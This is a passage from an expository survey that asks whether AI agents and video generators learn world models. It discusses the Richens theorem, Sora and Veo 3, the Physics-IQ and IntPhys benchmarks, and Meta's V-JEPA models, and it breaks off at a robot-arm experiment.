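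For an event with a probability of one half and an agent that succeeds 90 percent as often as the best one, the formula allows an error of up to 24 percentage points on goals of 11 steps, 7 points on goals of 101 steps and 2 points on goals of 1,001 steps. Even an agent that succeeds only 10 percent as often as the best one on goals of 1,001 steps must be accurate to within 7 points. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals depend only on the result of its next action needs no model.

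The assumptions are strong. The environment must have a finite number of states, its rules must never change, and the agent must be able to see the whole state. Every state must also be reachable from every other, so the example uses a plastic cup because a broken glass couldn't be made whole again. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to less general agents. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a good model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the result doesn't seem to require every assumption to hold exactly.

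The theorem supports part of the critics' case. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior doesn't require an internal one. If the theorem carries over to the real world, his claim is false for any agent that reliably reaches many kinds of distant goals. A general household robot, for example, would have to learn how households work.

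But the theorem applies however the agent was built and trained. An agent could acquire its world model by learning to do many different tasks, without a separate module or any training in prediction. This makes LeCun's distinction between agents that plan with a model and agents that only map situations to actions less sharp, because a good enough mapping contains the model. An agent built on a language model could therefore have a world model too. It also needs a model only of the environment in which it succeeds. An agent that handles long tasks in software must have learned how software behaves, but it may have learned nothing about physical objects such as cups.

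The result concerns agents that act, so it doesn't establish P5, the claim that answering questions about videos requires a world model, or show that a network could learn such a model by watching. It also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the agent contains the information.

### Whether tracking states amounts to understanding

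In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on whether networks like the Othello one contain real models or only learned rules of thumb. They also cite her among those who connect having a world model with understanding the world. For anyone who accepts that connection, an impossible street map is a reason to doubt that the network understands Manhattan. Gupta and Pruthi doubt the connection. They argue that understanding doesn't consist of keeping track of states and predicting the next one, though they don't deny that AI could understand things.

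Their first example comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Imagine a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall, arranged to test whether a number is prime. To test 641, you line up 641 dominoes at the start and tip the first. One stretch of dominoes falls only if the machine finds a divisor, and this time it stays standing. A world model that tracks every domino can predict this correctly. But it can explain why a certain domino in that stretch never fell only by the fact that its neighbors didn't fall either, while the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

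Their second example is mathematical proof. A program can go through a proof as a series of states and confirm that each step follows from the last. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people say they understand a proof only when they also know why the steps come in that order and which of them contains the main idea. The computer check of the Riemann hypothesis proof confirmed only that the steps were valid, so it doesn't show whether Claude understood the proof it helped to find.

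The last example is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. A student could picture the jumps perfectly and still not know that Bohr introduced them to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi argue that this student doesn't understand the theory, because understanding a theory includes knowing what problem it was meant to solve.

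The natural reply to the domino example is that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this would save the idea by making it nearly impossible to refute, since any explanation could then count as part of a world model. LeCun's version is open to this criticism because he wants models at many levels of abstraction, from particles to societies, with the higher levels ignoring most of the detail. But a higher level still has to make correct predictions. A network that had learned about primes could predict at once that the same stretch will stay standing for 643, while one that had learned only about individual dominoes would need to simulate thousands of falls. Tipping the first domino would test the prediction.

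## Whether generating video teaches a model physics

P5 holds that handling video well requires a model of how the world works. Answering questions about videos turned out to be a poor test of this, because a network can often get the answers without such a model. Generating video looks like a better test. A network that has to draw every frame of a row of dominoes toppling has to show them falling, and perhaps it can only make the fall look right if it has learned something about how things fall.

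*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out both sides of this argument. Supporters say that predicting the next frame of a video requires knowing how objects move, that things fall down, and that juice changes the color of water. Skeptics answer that a network can produce realistic video by reproducing common patterns from its enormous training set. They add that a network that only watches video never sees the effects of intervening, so it can hardly tell causes from coincidences. The strongest version of P5 is that producing realistic video at a large enough scale forces a network to learn physics.

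### OpenAI's claims for Sora

In February 2024, OpenAI presented Sora, which could generate up to a minute of high-definition video from a text prompt. It was a diffusion model that worked on patches of compressed video, each covering a small area of the frame for a short time. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) called scaling up such models "a promising path" toward general-purpose simulators of the physical world.

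The evidence was a set of videos generated by Sora. When the camera moved, people and objects kept their places in three-dimensional space. Things that went out of view often came back unchanged. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man eating a burger left bite marks. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora drew the game and controlled the player at the same time. Nobody had built objects or three-dimensional geometry into the network, and OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale".

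OpenAI also listed failures. Glass didn't shatter properly, food didn't always change when someone ate it, long clips lost coherence, and objects appeared from nowhere. Eating is on both lists, as one would expect if the model gets it right some of the time, but selected examples can't show how often it does.

*Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (2024), a position paper from the same month, argued more broadly that video generation could do for the physical world what language modeling had done for the digital one. But it also acknowledged that generators did badly on subjects their training data hardly covered. It suggested this was because high-resolution video contains a lot of detail too fine for people to see, and a network that concentrates on this detail generalizes poorly. This is close to LeCun's complaint about predicting every droplet, although the paper,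 unlike LeCun, favored generating pixels.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) made larger claims. It compared the first Sora to GPT-1 and suggested that Sora 2 might be the "GPT‑3.5 moment for video". It said that earlier generators bent reality to fulfill the prompt, so when a basketball player missed, the ball might jump into the hoop, whereas in Sora 2 it would bounce off the backboard. This difference matters because a simulator in which every action succeeds is useless for planning. A planner needs to find out which actions fail. But missed basketball shots are filmed so often that a network could learn to draw the rebound without learning much about bouncing in general. OpenAI acknowledged that the model still made many mistakes.

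In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. The app and website closed on April 26, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave September 24 as the closing date for the interface that other companies' software used. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power while every leading developer was short of it, and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, a spokesperson gave much the same reasons and added that the research team would continue with "world simulation research to advance robotics".

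The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described Sora as one of several server-intensive "side projects" that OpenAI had cut while Google and xAI kept working on video. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a Chinese summary of that report, OpenAI was negotiating in October to pass Sora to a new company that would sell it as a tool for filmmakers. Bill Peebles, who used to lead the Sora research, is one of the company's founders. The two sides hadn't agreed on terms, and it wasn't clear whether the new company would get the model's weights.

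This suggests that OpenAI's leaders did not think in early 2026 that video generation was the shortest way to general intelligence. If they had, they would probably have found the chips for it. None of this is evidence about whether Sora had learned any physics.

### Balls in a simulated world

When Sora draws a bouncing ball correctly, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has learned how balls move or is copying one of thousands of similar clips, because the training data is secret. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by making their own training videos with a simulator. The videos showed colored balls that roll at a constant speed, collide, or fly in an arc. They trained generators of Sora's type only on these videos, using between 30,000 and 3 million of them, though the network that compressed the frames was ready-made.

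Each generator received the first three frames of a new video, enough to work out how fast a ball was moving, and generated the rest. A program located the balls in the generated frames and calculated their speeds. The error was the average difference between these speeds and the correct ones.

Using larger models and more data worked very well when the sizes and speeds were within the range of the training data. For a ball rolling at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for a model with 310 million parameters and the most data. The program's own measurement error was 0.010, which left almost no room for improvement.

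On out-of-range cases, where the ball was larger, smaller, faster or slower than any in training, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data didn't reliably help. As the training set grew a hundredfold, a medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. A still larger model did no better.

Kang and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, in which every object is familiar but the combination is new. Here they used a more complicated simulator, in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and hit each other. Each video contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept ten of these for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. Six are enough to include every pair of types at least once. People then judged whether each generated video broke the laws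 of physics:

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Model parameters | Abnormal, familiar combinations | Abnormal, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 6 million | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

This is a success for scale. The number of videos and the number of combinations rose together, so the table alone can't show which one mattered, but Kang and colleagues credit the variety of combinations. The fourth column supports them. The model trained on six combinations already handled those six well, so it had enough examples of how each set of objects behaves but too few different sets.

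### Copying the nearest case

Further experiments suggest that the models were imitating similar training videos instead of learning a law. Kang and colleagues trained a model on balls that rolled from left to right at speeds between 2.5 and 4. When they then showed it slower balls, it sped them up. They trained a second model on the same videos plus mirror images, so that it also saw balls rolling from right to left. With this model, a slow ball moving right would sometimes turn around after the first few frames and roll left, which no law of motion allows. Imitating the most similar training video would explain this, because a slow ball moving right is almost as similar to a ball moving left as it is to a fast ball moving right.

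In another experiment, all the balls in the training data were red and all the squares were blue. When the model was given the opening frames of a blue ball, it generated a video in which the ball turned into a square. Red squares likewise turned into balls. This happened in all 1,400 tests. The researchers set other features against each other in the same way and found that the models matched new cases to training examples in a fixed order of priority: color, then size, then speed, then shape. This is almost the reverse of their importance in physics, since a ball's color has no effect on how it moves.

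The researchers call this case-based generalization, and it can involve combining old clips, not just replaying them. After seeing a square slide past a motionless ball, and a ball bounce off a wall next to a motionless square, a model could correctly generate both movements at once. Models could also join events in time, so that one ball hit another and the second then bounced off a wall.

The models were also good at filling gaps. When the training data for collisions left out a block of speeds but included speeds all around it, the error inside the block stayed small, and it grew large only outside the region the training data covered. With rolling balls, the size of the gap mattered. A model trained only on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4 shifted every speed in between toward the low or the high range. Training with a narrower gap gave good results, even with the same number of videos.

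This result can support either side. Critics conclude that the models never learned that a ball keeps its speed, one of the simplest physical laws, and that scale didn't help. Supporters conclude that a network only needs training data on all sides of a case, which the internet's enormous supply of video can provide. YouTube videos show things moving at nearly every speed that people encounter, so most of what people ask of a model trained on them will fall within the range of its training data. The small models' training data also contained no evidence that slow balls exist, whereas people who predict a slow ball correctly have seen many slow things.

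Kang and colleagues point out that real scenes vary in many ways at once (an object's speed, the camera angle, the position of a robot's joints), which makes video much harder to cover comprehensively than language. They suggest training on data with more varied combinations of these factors. They also found that video frames can lack the detail needed to predict an outcome. When a ball and a gap differed in width by about a pixel, the frames didn't show whether the ball would fit through, and the model generated a plausible video with the wrong outcome.

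It's hard to repeat this experiment on a finished generator. *PhysWeep* (2026) tries by asking open models for specific physical values inside and outside a chosen range and measuring the resulting videos. It requested 110 pendulum clips from one of them, LTX-Video, at two out-of-range swing rates, but only one clip passed the filter for measurement. That is too few to show whether the model would copy the nearest familiar pendulum.

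### Filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues tested trained video generators with a benchmark called Physics-IQ, for which they filmed 66 physical experiments with three cameras. In one, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of falling dominoes stops the chain. In others, someone drops a kettlebell or a piece of paper on a pillow, or lowers a burning match into water. Each video lasts eight seconds. The generator receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that clip if it accepts just a single image, usually with a description of the scene. It then has to generate the remaining five seconds.

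A program compares the result with the real continuation. Since the cameras stand still, any pixel that changes much between frames counts as movement. The basic measure is the overlap

overlap = (area with movement in both videos) / (area with movement in either video)

In the duck experiment, a model that lets all the dominoes fall gets a low overlap score, because half of its movement is in the wrong place. A second measure checks whether the movement also happens at the right time, a third measures the amount of movement, and a fourth compares the pixels directly. Motamed and colleagues filmed every experiment twice, because even real dominoes don't fall exactly the same way each time. The match between the two real videos counts as a score of 100.

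They also measured realism, by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video and asking which was generated. A generator that fools it completely would be caught only 50 percent of the time. These are the results for four of the eight versions they tested:

| Generator | Input | Physics-IQ score | Times Gemini caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | 3 seconds of video | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere | 3 seconds of video | 23.0 | 86.9% |
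| Runway Gen 3 | one frame | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | one frame | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora had by far the most convincing videos and the lowest physics score of all eight models. One of Runway's failures shows how a video can look fine in every frame and still show an impossible sequence of events. When the burning match touched the water, a candle appeared and the match lit it.

Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, but one may still exist, because with eight data points a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. Sora's score also partly reflects camera work. It often cut to a different shot despite instructions not to, and a cut makes the whole picture count as movement. A single frame also doesn't show how fast anything is moving. VideoPoet scored 20.3 with one frame and 29.5 with three seconds of video, so missing information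 may partly explain the other models' low scores. The candle is better evidence against the strong form of P5 than the lack of a significant correlation, because that failure doesn't depend on the scoring method.

### An audit of the scores

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) checked the benchmark and corrected 57.6 percent of the samples. More than a third of the prompts were unclear or wrong. One prompt didn't specify how fast a tennis ball was rolling toward a rubber duck, so a generator could reasonably show the ball stopping before it reached the duck. Rädsch and colleagues want a prompt to give a person enough information to predict the outcome without revealing it. They also removed movements unrelated to the experiment, made the existing instruction against camera movement more explicit, and added an instruction to show only the described setup and actions.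 With the original prompt, a generator called Wan 2.2 had added a human hand to a scene with a motionless duck.

They changed the scoring as well. The original score averaged the measurements over the whole dataset before comparing them with the second takes. The new one scores each sample separately:

score = ¼ · [ min(1, r₄/v₄) + min(1, v₁/r₁) + min(1, v₂/r₂) + min(1, v₃/r₃) ]

Here v₁ to v₃ are the three overlaps between the generated and the real video, and r₁ to r₃ are the same overlaps between the two real takes. The ratio of the pixel errors v₄ and r₄ is inverted because a smaller error is better. If the overlap is 0.2 for a generated video and 0.68 for the two real takes, that part of the score is 0.2/0.68, or about 0.29.

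These corrections changed the ranking of six newer generators, reversing the order of four of the 15 possible pairs. Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third, behind xAI's Grok Imagine and Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 moved up to fourth. Sora 2 rose from last to fifth, largely because better prompts stopped its camera from wandering, and P-Video fell to last.

By mid-2026 Sora 2, the successor to the model that OpenAI had called a step toward simulating reality, still ranked near the bottom, even on a fairer test. Rädsch and colleagues noticed that it did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so they may not have tested it at its best. But if better prompts and cleaner footage can change the rankings this much, small differences in scores are weak evidence of which model has learned more physics.

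### What Veo 3 could do without training

The best evidence for the other side comes from a study of Google's video generator Veo 3, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind, who helped to create Physics-IQ and advised on the audit, also worked on this study. Researchers once built separate language systems for translation, summarizing and answering questions, then found that one network trained to predict text could do all of these on request. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues ask whether video generators are about to do the same for vision.

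Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 a picture as the first frame, described a task in words, and looked at the eight-second video it generated. To have it find the edges of objects, for example, they asked for the edges to turn into black outlines and everything else to fade away. They generated 18,384 videos this way. They tried 62 tasks twelve times each and judged the results themselves, and they measured performance on seven more tasks systematically.

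Veo 3 could do a wide range of tasks that nobody had trained it to do. It outlined objects about as well as Google's image editor Nano Banana. When asked to line up the animals in a picture, it produced the correct number in up to 93 percent of cases, given ten attempts, while its predecessor Veo 2 did no better than chance. It also completed symmetrical patterns and used tools. Specialized systems, which can do only the tasks they were built for, were still better at the classic tasks. At detecting edges, for example, the best one scored 0.90 and Veo 3 scored 0.77.

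The maze test comes closest to reasoning. The models had to generate a video of a red circle sliding along the white paths of a maze to a green circle without crossing a wall, and a program checked the route. In five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 succeeded 78 percent of the time, while Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, succeeded 14 percent of the time. Wiedemer and colleagues compare the sequence of frames to the written steps of a language model and call it a "chain-of-frames".

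In the 78 percent figure, a maze counts as solved if any of ten attempts was correct. If all the mazes were equally hard, a success rate of 14 percent per attempt would produce that figure, because 1 − 0.86¹⁰ is about 0.78. If some were harder than others, the average rate must have been higher. For Veo 2, the same calculation gives 1.5 percent per attempt. The improvement is large either way, but a robot that plans by imagining its route can't use the best of ten attempts unless something else can identify the correct one.

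The results are also harder to interpret because Google's service has a language model rewrite each prompt before it reaches the generator. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably find the answer from the picture alone, so the generator must have contributed something on those tasks. On random symmetrical patterns, the best wording of the prompt beat the worst by 64 percentage points. Veo 3 also outlined objects better against a green background than a white one, possibly because green screens were common in its training data. Kang's models relied on color too.

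The study gives weaker evidence about physics than its range of tasks suggests. Veo 3 generated convincing examples of burning, floating, air resistance and reflection, and it could take objects off a pile in an order that didn't make the rest collapse. But the researchers judged these tasks by eye, and they left physics out of their systematic measurements on the grounds that other benchmarks already covered it. The maze task tests little physics, since its only law is that the circle may not cross a wall, and nothing in it has weight or speed.

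### Follow-up studies and the apple in the prompt

Later work has been more cautious about reasoning by video. In Zhou and colleagues' puzzle experiments, Gemini too often judged impossible clips to be possible. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) introduced Gen-ViRe, a benchmark for this kind of reasoning. It still describes generators like Veo 3 as potential world simulators, and credits Veo 3 with clips of a basketball bouncing down a staircase that respect gravity and conserve momentum.

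*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether video generators understand what they depict. If a prompt describes an apple falling from a tree and the apple in the video falls, the generator may have understood the scene or may have just followed the prompt. Viewers can't tell which from most demonstrations. This is also why Rädsch and colleagues insisted on prompts that don't contain the outcome.

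An earlier benchmark, *Towards World Simulator* (2024), instead included the outcome in the prompt. For example, the researchers added a sentence to a prompt about pouring juice in a space station, explaining that the liquid would form floating globules. If generators had failed only because they lacked this information, adding it should have fixed the errors, but the paper reports that it didn't easily fix them. It also found that larger models were better at the physical properties of single objects, but that scale might not be enough for events in which the motion itself follows a law. So the generators of 2024 had at least two problems, one of which was depicting an outcome even when the prompt described it. Sora 2 and Veo 3 are newer than that study and may well do better.

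### Worlds that respond to the user

Users can't influence a clip once an ordinary video generator has started making it. An interactive generator produces a few frames at a time and takes new input in between, so a user can walk through a scene, open a door or make it rain. It still predicts pictures, but its predictions depend on the user's actions, which brings it closer to what critics mean by a world model.

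Google DeepMind's Genie, from 2024, learned from videos of games without any record of which buttons the players had pressed, so it had to infer a set of possible actions from the changes between frames. When the company announced Genie 3 in August 2025, it said that users could explore the generated worlds in real time at 24 frames a second, and that the worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes. Genie 3's visual memory reached back about one minute, so if a user paints a wall and returns two minutes later, the paint may be gone.

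*Introducing Starchild-1* (Cameron, 2026) describes a model from the start-up Odyssey that generates picture and sound together and responds to text, speech and actions as they arrive. The model continues from its own output, so small errors build up, and Cameron notes that an error in the sound can quickly destabilize the picture and vice versa. He writes that the two stay synchronized over "extended interactions" but doesn't say how long those were. He also repeats the original expectation almost unchanged, writing that Odyssey sees Starchild-1 as an early step toward "general world intelligence".

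How long a generated world stays consistent is mainly a measure of memory. A room where nothing moves could stay the same for an hour even if the model had learned no physics, while a model that had learned physics perfectly could still fail to reproduce what was behind a door. The advantage of interactive generators for settling the dispute is that a researcher can return to the same scene, push the same glass a little harder each time, and check whether the distance it slides increases as it should.

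### Telling a law from interpolation

Such a test needs cases outside the range of the training data. Suppose a simulator produces a video of a ball falling under half the Earth's gravity, and a generator receives the first 0.2 seconds, during which the ball falls about 10 centimeters. If the generator has learned how falling bodies move, it can infer the weaker gravity from the first few frames, and the ball should have fallen 39 centimeters by 0.4 seconds. If it instead reproduces the kind of fall most common in its training data, the ball will start to accelerate at the normal rate and will have fallen about 49 centimeters by then.

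Even this might not be a new case. A fall under half gravity looks exactly like an ordinary fall played at 71 percent of normal speed, and the internet is full of slow-motion video. The scene would need something else that shows how fast time is passing, such as a ticking clock. It's very difficult to be sure that any test is outside the range of a generator's training data when that data is secret and comes from the internet, which is why Kang and colleagues had to train their own generator.

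Some tests don't depend on knowing the training data. One is to change a detail that can't affect the physics, such as a ball's color. If the ball's path or shape changes when it is painted blue, the generator isn't using a law of motion. Passing this test proves less, because a model could ignore color and still copy the nearest training example by size and speed. Another test is to measure the motion instead of judging it by eye. People accept a clip of a falling ball if it looks about right, but a law also predicts that a fall from four meters takes twice as long as a fall from one meter. A generator that has only learned what falls typically look like could easily get that ratio wrong.

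General intelligence may not require passing the hardest of these tests. Kang and colleagues point out that scientists took centuries to find Newton's laws, while any child can predict everyday events by combining pieces of past experience. If a child's understanding is the standard, then new combinations of familiar things are a fairer test than speeds never seen before. Scale helped most with these combinations, reducing the share of impossible videos from 67 percent to 10 percent. But the models still made mistakes a child wouldn't, such as turning a ball into a square because it was blue.

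## Predicting abstract representations instead of pixels

The generators that turned a blue ball into a square had learned to reproduce whole pictures, in which a ball's color matters as much as its path. LeCun instead wants networks to predict latent representations, which can leave out details that don't affect what happens. This approach is the critics' main alternative to generating video, and researchers have tested it on impossible events and on real robots.

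### The argument against predicting pixels

In a keynote at a computer vision conference in September 2026, LeCun told the audience to stop working on generative models. Leiphone summarizes his example of a camera pointing at the corner of a room. What the next frame shows depends on whether someone walks in or the light changes, and the current frame doesn't contain that information. The argument has four steps:

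1. Nobody can work out much of a future frame from the frames before it.
2. A network that has to produce the frame anyway will either spend its capacity on unpredictable detail or average over the possibilities.
3. The unpredictable detail rarely matters for deciding what to do.
4. So the network should predict a representation that leaves this detail out, and should learn for itself what to leave out.

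The first step is hard to dispute. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field of grass, where no model could predict the exact position of every blade. The third step is weaker because unpredictable things can be important. A robot can ignore the blades of grass, but it must allow for someone walking into the room. A network that learns only by predicting gets no signal about which unpredictable things matter.

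### Why the average of two futures is a blur

The claim about averaging is easiest to check with numbers. Suppose a ball rolls straight at a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. Let the next frame have only two pixels, one on each side of the post, with 1 for the ball and 0 for the background. The frame will be either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The network has to give a single guess, and its penalty is the sum of the squared differences:

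| Guess | Penalty if the ball goes left | Penalty if it goes right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best guess is a faint gray ball on both sides, which never happens. In a full-sized frame with many uncertain pixels, the best guess is a blur.

Modern generators avoid this blur because they don't have to give a single best guess. A token predictor gives each side a probability of 50 percent and picks one at random. If it picks the left, it then predicts the right-hand pixel given that the ball is on the left. A diffusion model starts from random noise. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a common type that follows a fixed path from each sample of noise to one finished video, so the ball goes left from some samples and right from others. Blur is therefore not an objection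 to Sora or Veo, but LeCun can still object that they use most of their computation to predict details such as grass.

The problem of averaging applies more directly to the networks that LeCun's side has built. V-JEPA 2 makes only one prediction of each representation. If the representation records which side the ball is on, that prediction can't cover both possibilities. V-JEPA 2 is trained on absolute differences instead of squared ones, so in the example every guess between the two futures has the same average penalty, and the penalty doesn't favor a sharp guess over a blend. LeCun's 2022 design included the variable z to allow for several possible futures, but V-JEPA 2 omits it.

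### How a JEPA learns

LeCun calls his alternative a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The versions for video, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, come from Meta, where he worked until he left to found his own company. They learn from ordinary video without labels:

1. The program cuts a short clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and hides many of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into latent representations.
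3. A second network, the predictor, takes these representations and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts a representation for each hidden block.
4. Another encoder processes the complete clip and produces the representations that the predictor should have found.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

In symbols, the loss is

L = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁

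where x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the complete clip, E and E′ are the two encoders, P is the predictor and Δ marks the missing positions. Nothing in the formula refers to pixels, so the network never has to draw the grass.

The formula also has a perfect but useless solution. If both encoders give every video the same list of numbers, the predictor can always be right and the loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA guards against it by never training the second encoder directly. Its weights θ′ slowly follow the weights θ of the first:

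θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ

With α at 0.999, for example, the second encoder moves a thousandth of the way toward the first at each step. The targets then change too slowly for both encoders to quickly end up outputting the same constant. This works in practice, but that useless solution still has a loss of zero.

*The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) describes LeJEPA, a newer method from 2025, as an attempt to replace such engineering tricks with a rule about how the representations should be distributed. The rule, called SIGReg, penalizes the network unless the representations of many different inputs form a bell-shaped cloud that spreads equally in all directions. A collapsed network gets a large penalty because it maps every input to the same point.

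The encoder can retain irrelevant detail. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, changed the hue, brightness or object color of test videos and trained simple classifiers on V-JEPA 2's representations. The classifiers identified the version of a scene in 97.7 percent of cases, so the representations still contained information about appearance. Appearance had less effect on the deeper layers. For example, a change of hue moved the representation by 57 percent of the typical distance between unrelated videos in the first layer, but only 8 percent in the last.

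### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test babies' understanding of physics by showing them a possible and an impossible scene and measuring how long they look at each. A longer look at a ball that vanishes behind a screen suggests that the baby expected it to reappear. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test of V-JEPA. The network received the first part of a video and predicted the representations of the following frames. The researchers used the distance between these predictions and the representations of the actual frames as a measure of surprise. The network passed if surprise was higher for the impossible video, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance.

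V-JEPA scored 98 percent on a set of simple animated scenes called IntPhys, and on a private part of that set it did at least as well as people. It scored 66 percent on a second set, GRASP, and 62 percent on a third, InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2, which learns by predicting hidden pixels, and two multimodal language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, which had to pick the impossible video from a pair. All three did only slightly better than networks with random weights.

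A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos still scored above 70 percent on every property that Garrido and colleagues examined, although it went through those hours about 2,000 times. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered scores by only about five points, so the exact prediction task mattered little. The kind of video mattered more, since training on short clips of people handling objects gave results close to guessing. V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects persist and keep their shape. A smaller version showed no clear advantage over untrained networks on solidity, collisions and constant color.

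Some psychologists believe that people are born with basic knowledge of objects. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a machine, at least, doesn't need this knowledge built in. This supports P6, the premise that watching is enough, when it is limited to expectations about what an observer will see. The comparison with pixel prediction is less certain, because V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 were also trained on different videos.

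### A harder test

A later test from Meta puts the 98 percent in perspective. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should hit it and change direction, and if not, the ball should roll straight on. Swapping the endings gives two impossible videos in which every movement is possible somewhere else, so a network can't find them by looking for an unusual movement. These are the best results for each model in percent:

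| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | learned representations | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | learned representations | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos | compressed video | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | | | 96.4 | 92.4 |

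V-JEPA's large lead disappears on the harder test. V-JEPA 2 scores highest, but it beats a language model by only two points on the main set and by almost nothing on the held-out set. The IntPhys results in the first column also fit poorly with LeCun's argument. Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, came within two points of V-JEPA 2, although it works on video compressed to preserve the picture rather than to drop unpredictable detail.

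V-JEPA's short memory may explain part of the failure, since it processes only three or four seconds of video at a time and the new videos last about ten. Garrido and colleagues had suggested training on video of what babies see. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) cites a 2025 study that tried this and reported limited results on IntPhys 2.

### What the surprise measures

A high prediction error can also mean that a video is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to physics. Hristov and colleagues tested this with an animated ball that falls toward either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at that height or keeps falling. Stopping on the platform and falling through the gap are normal, and the other two combinations are impossible.

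V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, both over the gap and on the platform. The simplest explanation is that the network predicted a falling ball would keep falling, whatever was underneath. Over the gap this looks like knowledge of gravity, but on the platform the error was higher for a ball landing than for a ball passing through solid matter. When Hristov and colleagues set a single threshold for calling a video impossible, the network wrongly flagged about 69 percent of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed normally.

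In a different set of videos, a still clip made by repeating one frame usually gave a higher error than the original moving clip. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* adds that most tests sum the surprise over large areas or long stretches of video, so a high total may come from something other than the impossible event.

V-JEPA 2 may still have learned something about physics. A classifier trained on its representations could tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 57.9 percent accuracy, while one trained on VideoMAEv2's did no better than chance. But the same method also produces evidence that video generators learn about physics. Esmati and colleagues ran three generators backward from existing videos to noise and trained classifiers on their internal states along the way. For the best generator, WAN, the classifiers averaged 81 percent on IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with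 71 percent for V-JEPA 2. Classifiers trained on the compressed video that the generators start from scored 50 percent, so the information must have come from the generators' own processing.

A network can therefore learn something about physical plausibility by learning to generate pictures, even if it then generates physically impossible ones. This is evidence against the claim that only prediction in an abstract space produces such knowledge. However, the result shows only that a trained classifier can extract this information from the network, and a robot needs a model whose predictions it can use directly.

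### From a million hours of video to a robot arm

Robots provide a more practical test, because a plan based on bad predictions fails. Assran and colleagues first trained V-JEPA 2's encoder, with up to a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. This network could predict missing parts of a video but not the effects of actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including the arm's movements. This version, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes actions as input, so it is a world model in the strict sense.

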